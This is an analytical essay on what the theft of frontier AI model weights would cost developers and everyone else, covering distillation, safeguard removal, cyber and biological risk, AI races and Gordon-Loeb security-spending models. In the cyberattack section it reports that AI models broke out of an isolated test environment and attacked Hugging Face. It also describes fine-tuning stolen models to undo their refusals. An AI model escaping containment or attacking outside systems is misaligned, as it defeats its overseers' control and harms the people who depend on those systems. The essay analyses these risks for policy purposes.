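Loss of trust is harder to estimate. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The warning concerned safety incidents in general, but a theft that led to a disaster would probably have the same effect. If another developer's carelessness allowed the theft, Anthropic would be harmed too, much as TransUnion and Experian lost value after the Equifax breach. Because rivals would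 bear some of the damage, the careless developer's own loss would be smaller than the industry's total loss.

A theft might ruin a company like Anthropic if it permanently slowed the company's growth. Anthropic's cash reserves would carry it through a bad year or two, but its cloud agreements average between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, which is not far below its current revenue. It can pay that if it keeps growing. To slow its growth permanently, a thief would have to do much more damage than reselling the current model would.

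### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that hackers could get at its models and other intellectual property. It mentioned states, insiders, applicants who use a false identity to get a job, and employees under pressure from outsiders, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Such warnings give little indication of how large the loss would be. Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Investors may sue a company over a risk it left out.

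Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported. The delay is better evidence than a list of risks, because the company gave something up. A company interested only in profit would accept such a delay if it expected to avoid a larger loss. But Anthropic says it also cares about misuse of its models, so the delay may partly reflect concern for losses that would fall on others.

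Other evidence suggests that L is too small to justify every useful security measure. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, called for public investment in security measures that individual companies "cannot justify commercially". Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security and might profit from such spending. Still, if a theft threatened to ruin a trillion-dollar company, it would be odd if the company couldn't justify useful protection commercially.

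### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can get some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model also writes out its reasoning, the competitor's model can learn the steps as well as the result. The copy is partial because the competitor's model learns only what the questions bring out, and the competitor still needs a model of its own to train.

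Distillation is often legitimate. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), Black Forest Labs used it to make smaller versions of its own image generator, and OpenAI offers tools that let business customers do something similar. Distillation becomes a form of taking when a competitor does it against the developer's terms.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. According to the agencies, the six companies had sent millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024 and collected billions of tokens (short pieces of text) in reply. They got around regional restrictions through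 a grey market of intermediaries, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. The agencies believe that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development and saves them a great deal of time and money. They call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

The list of models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1, so it can only have contributed to later versions. The agencies also don't say how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation, which one would need to know to work out how much distillation cost the American developers.

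Developers can make distillation harder. The agencies advise them to look for accounts with unnatural patterns of use, to share their findings with one another, and to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. They can also limit how much reasoning they show, or quietly pass suspicious requests to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An honest customer who triggered these defences would get worse answers without knowing why, so developers have a commercial reason not to overdo them.

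If competitors can already copy much of a released model by distilling its answers, they gain less from stealing its weights, and to that extent the developer loses less. The developers' growth also suggests that they can survive a lot of copying. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while, according to the agencies, several companies were distilling its models.

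Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that distillation lets foreign competitors close a gap that American limits on chip exports are supposed to preserve. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, which supports the company's case for those limits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) warns that a distilled model may have the original's abilities without its safety measures. That would mostly endanger people other than the developer.

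Distillation can't replace the theft of an unreleased model, though, because outsiders can't send the model questions. Competitors therefore have no easy substitute for the thefts that could cost a developer the most.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Algorithmic insights are another partial substitute for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are just a few lines of code. He was sure people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding, as TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”* reported. He was asking for more government help at the time and did not explain how he arrived at the figure.

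Securing the weights does not stop an employee from describing a training method to a rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal such insights, and their main remedy is to divide each insight so that few people or systems hold all of it. At the highest levels of protection, this could involve isolated buildings, thorough background checks, and limits on travel and remote work. A developer that worries chiefly about losing its lead might reasonably spend some of its security budget on protecting insights and less on the weights.

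Banerjee expects that an attacker able to steal the weights would probably have taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets too. He also suggests that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might reveal some of them to a thief who asked it the right questions, although a reader of his post doubted that this would work. Losing both the weights and the secrets would be much worse for the developer than losing the weights alone, because the thief could build better models later as well as run the current one.

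### What free release shows about value

Some companies give their weights away. Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, and the French developer Mistral has published many of its own. This suggests that weights are not always a company's most valuable possession.

Some developers release weights for free, for reasons that have to do with how they make money. Meta earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising, so it loses little when others run Llama for free, and outside programmers may improve the software Meta uses. Mistral gains publicity from its free models and sells access to its other models. The value of weights to their developer thus depends on its business as well as on the model's abilities, and the same weights could be worth billions to a company that sells access to them but very little to one that sells advertising.

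The fact that some companies publish their weights does not show that Anthropic or OpenAI would lose little if theirs were stolen. A company publishes a model when it expects the publicity and outside help to be worth more than the lost sales, and that judgment applies only to that particular model. Black Forest Labs published smaller versions of its image generator but kept the premium model for sale, which suggests that it expected to lose more by giving the premium one away. Unlike a company that publishes its weights, the victim of a theft also gets no goodwill and does not choose the date or the licence.

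### From nothing to $100 billion

Rough figures for a company worth $1 trillion with annual sales of $65 billion show how much L depends on the kind of theft. The percentages in the table are assumptions.

| Outcome of the theft | Assumption | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A spy agency uses the model in secret | No customer leaves and nobody finds out | Close to zero |
| A weak competitor sells access | It takes 2 percent of sales for four months | About $430 million in sales |
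| An activist publishes the weights | The developer loses 10 percent of sales for a year | $6.5 billion in sales |
| Investors lose confidence | The company's value falls by 10 percent | $100 billion in company value |

In the second case, four months of sales come to $21.7 billion, and 2 percent of that is about $430 million. If the company could cut its costs in proportion, and its profit margin were 11 percent like Anthropic's, it would lose about $48 million in profit. If it could not cut its costs at all, it would lose the full $430 million, which is still less than 0.05 percent of the company's value.

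The loss in the last case is about 230 times as large. A 10 percent fall is more than the Council of Economic Advisers found for ordinary companies. Its average for all cyber incidents, 0.8 percent, would mean a loss of $8 billion here. Its figure for stolen intellectual property, 6.3 percent, would mean $63 billion, but it is based on five incidents. However, estimates of an AI company's value can change a lot without any theft. Some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value by a quarter within a week in October 2026. Investors who feared that a theft had ended the company's lead might well lower their estimate by 10 percent.

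If investors were wrong and the share price recovered, most of the loss would disappear. The company would suffer lasting harm mainly if it had to sell shares in the meantime. A company that planned to sell a 5 percent stake for $50 billion would raise only $45 billion after the fall. The weeks before a listing are a particularly bad time for a theft to become public, so a developer has a strong reason to tighten its security beforehand.

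The developer would permanently lose $100 billion only if the theft reduced its profits from models it has not yet built. A rival could reduce those profits if it had an unreleased model, or both weights and algorithmic insights. The developer probably would not lose that much if a spy agency quietly used last year's model, however much the agency harmed other people.

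## Which losses from stolen weights would fall on others?

American politicians have started to worry that stolen weights could harm people outside the company. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on their defences and on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to get at their weights. According to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Khanna warned that a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity if it stole advanced weights, and that China could wipe out America's lead in AI with one click.

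Khanna's two warnings involve different victims. A lost lead would hurt the United States and benefit China, while a terrorist group with a powerful model could hurt people anywhere. The developer would bear only its own share of either loss.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) said they knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and RAND had counted one or two leaks by 2024. The evidence for each kind of harm therefore comes mostly from what models have done while under their developers' control.

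### Removing the safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also monitor what customers ask for, block some requests and close suspicious accounts. A thief who runs a copy on other computers avoids all of this monitoring. The thief can also undo the refusal training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further, on examples of it complying with harmful requests.

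Bengio and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of open-weight models. They expect stolen closed weights to pose similar risks, potentially without any precautions a developer can take before a planned release. They also point out that thieves don't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

Leaving harmful material out of the training data works better. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may remove some of the model's useful abilities. It might help with biology, where a developer could leave out a fairly narrow body of knowledge. It would probably help much less with hacking, since finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing it, and customers pay for those skills.

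The developer can't repair a stolen copy or switch it off, and Gekker and colleagues warn that a thief could give many others a version without safeguards. The theft could also endanger people who use the original. Attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to Bengio and colleagues. An exact copy should be even more useful, because a thief could test it for as long as necessary with nobody watching.

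### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the harm that current models could most plausibly cause. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because the model could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported. In June it released Fable, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. The Commerce Department then ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models worldwide within hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*.

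The department cited its powers over technology that a foreign military or spy agency could obtain, according to a news report posted by Representative Liccardo's office. It lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added more safeguards (Zimmermann, 2026, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*). A foreign spy agency that stole the weights could remove those safeguards.

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as saying it was probably the first time an AI system had done something like that so autonomously. If models can do this without being told to, a thief who stole such models and chose their targets could presumably do at least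 as much damage.

The victims would be the owners of the hacked systems and the people who depend on them, such as a hospital's patients or a power company's customers. Their losses would depend partly on whether defenders could use the same model. In June more than 50 security leaders asked the government to lift its restrictions on Mythos and Fable because the bans hampered efforts to stop attacks, according to Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026). Defenders with access to the model can find and repair many of the flaws first, which gradually makes a stolen copy less dangerous. Small organisations that are slow to install repairs would remain exposed the longest.

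### Biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons is weaker, but the possible harm is far greater. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. According to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress About AI*, they saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to obtaining biological weapons would meaningfully erode.

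According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers had already added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. That doesn't show that the models would have helped. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which is why screening DNA orders makes sense. A catastrophe of this kind may therefore depend on later models, though the developers aren't sure.

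If stolen weights helped someone cause a pandemic, people in countries with no AI industry could die. The pandemic could also cost far more than any company is worth, whereas a developer's shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares.

### What a rival state would gain

In April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked nine AI companies whether they could keep their weights from Chinese spies, and whether they had a policy of reporting thefts to the government. They wrote in a letter, published by Senator Banks's office in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), that stealing weights was more like stealing a finished product than a blueprint.

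The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* lists what China might do with a stolen model. Chinese hackers could use it to write malware that evades detection or to find unknown flaws in American infrastructure. The Chinese military already uses American open-source models, so it would probably use stolen ones too. A shortage of chips would limit how widely China could run a large model, but it could distil the stolen one into smaller, cheaper models, which would also let it get around some of the American limits on chip exports.

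Current models can already help with hacking and espionage, and the losses would fall on the people and governments that the thief spied on or attacked. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states try to preserve their power relative to one another, so a government may count a rival's gain as its own loss even if the rival never attacks.

Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power very suddenly and undermined other states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the improvement were gradual, other states could keep up. If stolen weights could ever give a thief this advantage, they would have to come from later models.

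### A thief who can't control the model

A thief could also cause harm by accident. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes a scenario in which a state steals a very powerful model from an American developer and deploys it before anyone has put proper safeguards in place, causing a widespread loss of control. This could hurt the thief's own country as much as any other.

The Hugging Face attack suggests that even a developer can struggle to contain its own models. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that the company ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem. A thief would probably know less than the developer about how the model misbehaves, and might have stolen it before the developer finished its safety training.

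However, a spy agency has good reasons to run a stolen model on isolated computers, including to hide the theft. With current models, an accident might resemble the attack on Hugging Face, which the company contained. The widespread loss of control in the scenario would require a more capable model.

### Other developers and the national lead

A thief that sold cheap models based on stolen weights would take customers from other developers as well as from the one it robbed. The other developers' lost sales count as E, since those developers had no say in the robbed developer's security.

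Someone else's poor security can also expose a developer's models. In October 2026 Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, reported that hackers had got into customers' accounts, which it was responsible for protecting. The hackers gained access to payment information and, in some cases, to confidential data and partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026).

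The loss of the national lead, which worried Khanna, is harder to value. Gekker and colleagues think a theft could erase years of technological advantage. But distillation may already have eroded much of that lead, leaving less for a theft to destroy. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models.

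Part of this loss is someone else's gain. If a Chinese company used stolen weights to offer a cheaper service, American companies and their workers would lose, while the Chinese company and its customers would benefit. An American official might count only the loss, but someone who valued everyone's interests equally would subtract the benefit. They might find that losing a commercial lead did little harm overall, though losing a military lead could still be very dangerous.

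### Why a larger private loss does not shrink the others

A developer with more to lose from theft may prevent more thefts, but any theft that succeeds will harm other people just as much. Similarly, the chemical plant's owner had more reason to hire guards once the plant housed an expensive machine, but the tank still held as much toxic gas.

The developer's loss from a theft and everyone else's loss may both grow as models improve. Suppose, using invented figures, that the theft of one model would cost its developer $10 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and that for a later model the figures are $40 billion and $160 billion. The developer's loss has quadrupled, but its share of the total has fallen from a third to a fifth. The share could also rise if the model improved at something like bookkeeping, which would make it more valuable to customers without making it much more dangerous.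 Better knowledge of how to build a biological weapon would lower the share, because it would make the model much more dangerous but attract very few customers.

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) reports that advocates of light regulation think companies already have strong reasons to act responsibly, because they want to avoid Chinese domination and technical catastrophes. They have a point, since the people who run these companies would have to live through a catastrophe too. But a company that spent a billion dollars to make a pandemic less likely would pay the full amount, while nearly all of the benefit would go to others. Arnold compares the leading developers to private nuclear facilities and thinks the risk to the country calls for more security than a commercial company would choose.

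### If a similar model will soon be free

Theft does less harm if the thief could soon have downloaded an equally good model. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and Zimmermann described the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Suppose that criminals with a stolen closed model would do $500 million of damage a month, and that an open-weight model will match it in eight months (the figures are invented). The theft then adds eight months of damage, or $4 billion, because after that the criminals could do the same damage with the open-weight model.

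Freely available models also have benefits. Hugging Face, for example, first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards could not distinguish the company's defensive work from an attack. It then contained the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. The same article describes a letter in which more than 20 companies argued that closed models "can be breached" and that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models adds to the danger.

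Both sides of this debate have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and stricter scrutiny of those models would help their business. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Nvidia, which signed the companies' letter, sells the chips that people need to run open-weight models.

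The argument from open models is a good reason to count only the harm that theft adds, but that harm could still be large. Eight months could be enough for defenders to repair the flaws that a new model can find, and a thief who had the model from the start would deny them that time. Thieves may also steal unreleased models, which are further ahead of the open ones. If the House committee is right about where China's progress comes from, the open models are close behind partly because their makers learn from the closed ones. They might fall further behind if American developers got better at preventing this.

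Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, thinks security would still matter even if China caught up. In a talk published as *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), she argued that two evenly matched countries would have strong reasons to sabotage each other's models, and that stolen secrets can help them do so. Other states with capable hackers would still want the weights.

### Could better security make a race worse?

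Some people argue that theft could even benefit others, because it makes winning a race to build powerful AI less rewarding. The short online post *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse* compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring little money or power, so few would invest in it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build a very powerful model could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a strong reason to race.

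Suppose, using invented numbers, that being the only country with such a model is worth 10 points a month, and that facing a rival who has the only one is worth −10 points a month. If the loser can steal the weights after two months, winning is worth 20 points and losing is worth −20, a difference of 40. If the weights stay safe for a year, the difference is 240. Better security therefore increases both the benefit of winning and the harm from losing.

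A more intense AI race could hurt everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research. Officials afraid of falling behind might even accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of the technology. Katzke and Futerman add that a state which can't keep up might attack its rival's data centres. Theft gives the weaker state another way to keep up, so on this reasoning very good security could make an attack more tempting.

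Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts part of this. It cites possible theft as one reason to think that the winner of a race may not gain a decisive advantage, and to modestly lower estimates of the expected benefits of racing. However, it calls these considerations inconclusive, partly because AI might help developers prevent cyberattacks reliably.

The argument predicts that nobody would invest much in powerful AI while security is poor, but the post notes that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. One explanation is that investors don't expect a theft to cost them much, which fits the small private losses that many kinds of theft would cause. If so, better security would not greatly increase the reward for companies. It might still matter to governments, which care more about what their rivals can do.

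The author also set aside misuse, but admitted that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries about it. A stolen model goes first to whoever was willing and able to steal it, rather than evenly to responsible governments, and the thief can remove the safeguards and pass it on.

Theft could also speed up an AI race. Gekker and colleagues expect it to make race dynamics worse, presumably because a leader whose rival has just caught up has no time to spare for safety. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which players acted out an AI race. Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all of them. The study concludes that poor security is one of the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war late in a race. These games reflect what the players and organisers find plausible, so they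 are weak evidence of what real governments would do.

Good security might also help countries agree not to race. Katzke and Futerman think states would prefer mutual restraint if each could check that the others were complying. Gekker and colleagues suggest that hardware that controls where weights can go could provide some of that assurance. Overall, the racing argument is a reason to expect somewhat less benefit from better security. It probably doesn't make theft good for the rest of the world, since the race is already intense at today's level of security and theft would add misuse.

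### What an estimate of E would need

There is no agreed estimate of E, and figures for stolen intellectual property are no substitute. For instance, The Cipher Brief cites an FBI estimate that Chinese theft and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year, but most of that loss falls on the companies themselves.

An estimate of the losses to others would have to start with who might steal the weights and what each thief would do with them. For each kind of harm, the expected loss that the theft adds is the damage multiplied by how much the stolen model raises the probability of that harm.

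Suppose a theft raises the chance of a $5 billion cyberattack by 20 percentage points, adding an expected loss of $1 billion. If it also raises the chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by 0.01 percentage points, that adds another $1 billion. If the true increase is 0.1 points, the pandemic instead adds $10 billion and accounts for most of the total. No experiment could reliably distinguish a chance of one in 10,000 from one in 1,000, so two careful people could easily produce estimates of E that differ severalfold.

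Experiments could still narrow the range. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Researchers could remove a closed model's safeguards, as a thief would, and compare it with the best open-weight model instead of with no AI. That would give a rough estimate of what the thief gains, but not of how many people want to use a model for harm or how quickly defenders would respond. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up, even if each one seems acceptable compared with the models already available.

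For some decisions, a rough lower limit on E is enough. If a security measure costs $1 billion and makes a theft 5 percentage points less likely, it is worth buying when the total loss from the theft would exceed $20 billion. A developer that expected to lose $5 billion itself would not buy it. Showing that others would lose more than $15 billion would be enough to justify the measure.

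## How much protection does a larger private loss buy?

A developer with more to lose from a theft has more reason to prevent one. But doubling the potential loss won't necessarily halve the chance of a theft. Each extra million dollars spent on security usually reduces the risk by less than the last one did, and thieves may try harder to get something more valuable. Economists have modelled both effects, and how much a larger loss lowers the chance of theft depends heavily on whether the thief responds.

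### The best amount to spend

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company adds no further security. L is what the company would lose in a successful attack, and z is what it spends on further security. In the model, more spending always lowers the chance of a successful attack, but each extra dollar lowers it by less, and no amount brings it to zero.

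Gordon and Loeb also allow for the chance that nobody attacks. They hold this chance fixed and reduce the loss accordingly. A frontier developer can assume that somebody will attack, so for weights L is the full private loss.

One of their formulas for the remaining chance of theft is v/(αz + 1), where z is the amount spent on security, v is the chance of theft when z is zero, and α measures how much protection a dollar buys. If α is 0.1 per $1 million, the first $10 million halves the chance of theft. Halving it again takes another $20 million, and the next halving takes $40 million more.

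The company wants to minimise the sum of its spending and its expected loss:

z + vL/(αz + 1)

An extra dollar of security reduces the expected loss by αvL/(αz + 1)² dollars. At first that may be far more than a dollar, but it shrinks as spending grows. The company should stop when the extra dollar saves exactly one dollar, which happens when (αz + 1)² = αvL. Solving for z gives the best amount to spend:

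z* = (√(vαL) − 1)/α

If vαL is below 1, even the first dollar spent on security saves less than a dollar, so the company should spend nothing. Otherwise, it should spend until the chance of theft falls to √(v/(αL)). Because of the square root, L must be four times as large to halve that chance and a hundred times as large to cut it to a tenth.

### The 37 percent ceiling

Gordon and Loeb are best known for the rule of thumb that a company should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss on security. The expected loss, vL, is the chance of suffering a loss without further security spending (v) multiplied by the size of that loss (L). A company with a 20 percent chance of losing $100 million has an expected loss of $20 million, so it should spend at most about $7.4 million.

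The number comes from a more general version of the formula, v/(αz + 1)^β, in which a higher β (beta) makes the risk fall faster. Gordon and Loeb showed that the best amount to spend, as a share of vL, can't exceed (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1). This ceiling is 25 percent when β is 1 and about 30 percent when β is 2, and it approaches 1/e, or 36.8 percent, as β grows. They found the same 1/e ceiling for a second, quite different-looking formula, v^(αz + 1).

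The ceiling doesn't hold for every formula. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a plain-language guide to the model, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the ceiling to many other formulas, but Willemson and Hausken showed that it can fail when Lelarge's assumptions don't hold. It can also fail if a company has to pay a large fixed sum before it gets any protection.

The 37 percent ceiling is of little use for a frontier developer anyway, because the best share of the expected loss to spend on security falls as the stakes rise. With β at 1, that share peaks at 25 percent, when αvL equals 4. A developer with a 20 percent chance of losing $20 billion has an expected loss of $4 billion, so the ceiling is almost $1.5 billion. If α is 0.1 per $1 million and β is still 1, the best amount is only $190 million, or less than 5 percent of the expected loss.

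The second formula implies that some information may be too vulnerable to be worth protecting. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, a company that could lose $400,000 should spend money on security only if its vulnerability is between about 10 and 70 percent. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it a given sum hardly helps, as when a company tries to keep the planned sale of a division secret after many people have learned of it. If a developer thought, as some of RAND's experts did, that top-priority state operations can't be stopped, it might reasonably spend its money on stopping weaker attackers.

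### Adding other people's losses

In 2015 Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou extended the model to external losses. As *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains, they added the company's private loss (L) to the losses of other organisations and individuals (E) to get the total social loss. The same calculation with L + E in place of L gives the best amount of security spending for society as a whole.

In an invented example, a developer faces a 20 percent chance of theft each year, α is 0.1 per $1 million, and a theft would cost the developer $20 billion and everyone else $180 billion. Measured in millions of dollars, vαL is 0.2 × 0.1 × 20,000, or 400. Its square root is 20, so the developer should spend (20 − 1)/0.1, or $190 million, which lowers the chance of theft to 0.2/20, or 1 percent. If the losses of others are counted, vα(L + E) is 4,000 and the best amount to spend is $622 million.

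The table compares this developer with a smaller one whose own loss would be $500 million and whose theft would cost others $4.5 billion.

| Developer and losses counted | Yearly spending | Remaining chance of theft | Expected yearly loss to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, own loss only | $22 million | 6.3% | $285 million |
| Small, all losses | $90 million | 2.0% | $90 million |
| Large, own loss only | $190 million | 1.0% | $1.8 billion |
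| Large, all losses | $622 million | 0.32% | $570 million |

A larger private loss leads to better protection here. The large developer has 40 times as much to lose as the small one, spends about nine times as much on security, and is about one-sixth as likely to suffer a theft.

However, both developers leave the chance of theft about 3.2 times as high as it should be. This ratio equals √(1 + E/L), and it is the same for both because the losses to others (E) are nine times the private loss (L) in each case. Making the model more valuable lowers the ratio only if L grows faster than E. If the large developer's own loss doubled to $40 billion and E stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about 2.3, but if E doubled too, the ratio would not change.

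Theft from the large developer is less likely, but each theft does 40 times as much damage to others, so the expected loss to others is over six times as high (last column). In this model, if L and E grow in proportion, a self-interested developer reduces the chance of theft, but the expected loss to others still rises.

The figures depend heavily on the formula. Under the second one, v^(αz + 1), with the same inputs, the large developer would spend only about $40 million and leave a 0.03 percent chance of theft. If it counted everyone's losses, it would spend just $14 million more and cut the chance of theft by a factor of ten, so the incentive gap would be cheap to close. Nobody has measured which formula fits model weights better. That would be hard, because it requires knowing how often each kind of attack succeeds at each level of spending.

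Some risk may also be impossible to remove by spending. Gordon and Loeb find that the 37 percent ceiling still holds in this case. If 1 percentage point of the large developer's 20 percent risk were irreducible, the developer would spend about $185 million and end up with a risk of about 2 percent. Even if L were ten times as large, the risk would fall only to about 1.3 percent. The strongest attackers may well pose this kind of irreducible risk, since RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5.

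### What the first model leaves out

Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their model covers a single period, so it does not account for how defences age and new weaknesses appear. They also say they did not intend it for national assets or catastrophic losses. Model weights could be a national asset and their theft a catastrophic loss, so the calculation with E is a rough illustration at best.

One reason for excluding very large losses is that the model assumes a company is indifferent between a certain loss of $200 million and a 1 percent chance of losing $20 billion. A company that a $20 billion loss could ruin would probably pay more than $200 million to avoid that chance. Farrow's *Integrating Cyber Losses into the Standard Microeconomics of the Consumer and Firm* suggests that this risk aversion may matter for intellectual property central to a firm. If so, a frontier developer would spend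 more than the formula gives.

A developer would also spend more if the same measures protected other assets besides the weights. Strict control over employees' access, for instance, also protects algorithmic insights and customers' data. Gordon and Loeb leave out spending that protects several sets of information at once, so the L in their formula would have to include the potential losses from all of them.

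However, the model describes what a company should do, and many seem to do less. Abrardi and colleagues cite a Bank of Italy survey in which nearly 90 percent of companies acknowledged the risk of cyberattacks. In an earlier Italian study, median spending on security was only €4,530, about 15 percent of a typical worker's yearly gross wages. Senior executives of private American firms also reported widespread underinvestment in a survey by Gordon and others, who blamed the difficulty of measuring the benefits and a habit of waiting to see what happens. Companies that had already suffered an attack were more likely to invest. Waiting for a first attack is a bad way to protect weights, because the owner can't get a stolen copy back. But frontier developers are unusually rich and technically skilled, so the habits of ordinary Italian companies may be a poor guide to theirs.

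### When security comes in steps

The formulas assume that a company can buy security a dollar at a time. Gordon and Loeb admit that real investments often come in larger pieces. They argue that a smooth curve is still a reasonable approximation because a company can often spread out its spending, dismiss security staff and resell equipment.

Buying security in fixed units, rather than in any amount, changes the best level of spending only slightly. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives the example of an imaginary household appliance maker that buys security in units of $1 million. For information worth $100 million with a 20 percent chance of a breach, the first million cuts the expected loss by $10 million, the second by $3.3 million, the third by $1.7 million and the fourth by exactly $1 million, so the company stops there. The optimum under the smooth formula is about $3.5 million.

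A large step between security levels can reverse the decision. If the next level costs the large developer another $2 billion a year and cuts its chance of theft from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, then with $20 billion at stake, upgrading would reduce its expected loss by $180 million. The developer would be more than $1.8 billion a year worse off.

The upgrade would save the developer and everyone else together more than it costs only if L + E exceeds about $222 billion ($2 billion divided by 0.009). In the example, L + E is $200 billion, so the upgrade would not be worth buying even counting everyone's losses. If E were $300 billion instead of $180 billion, the upgrade would save $2.9 billion a year, well above its $2 billion cost, but the developer would still save only $180 million. The developer would buy it out of pure self-interest only if its private loss exceeded about $222 billion,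 more than twice the $100 billion that a trillion-dollar company would lose if investors marked it down by 10 percent.

A larger private loss adds no protection unless it is large enough to justify the next security upgrade. A developer that would lose $200 billion would turn down the upgrade, just as one that would lose $20 billion would. The chemical plant's owner faced the same kind of choice over the reinforced building, because half a building would not have kept anyone out.

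If security improves only in large steps, a worthwhile middle option may also be unavailable. On the smooth curve, an extra $432 million a year would cut the large developer's risk from 1 to 0.32 percent and save $1.4 billion in total. If the only alternative to the existing defences is a $2 billion upgrade, society has to choose between too little protection and too much, even though a moderate improvement would be worth paying for.

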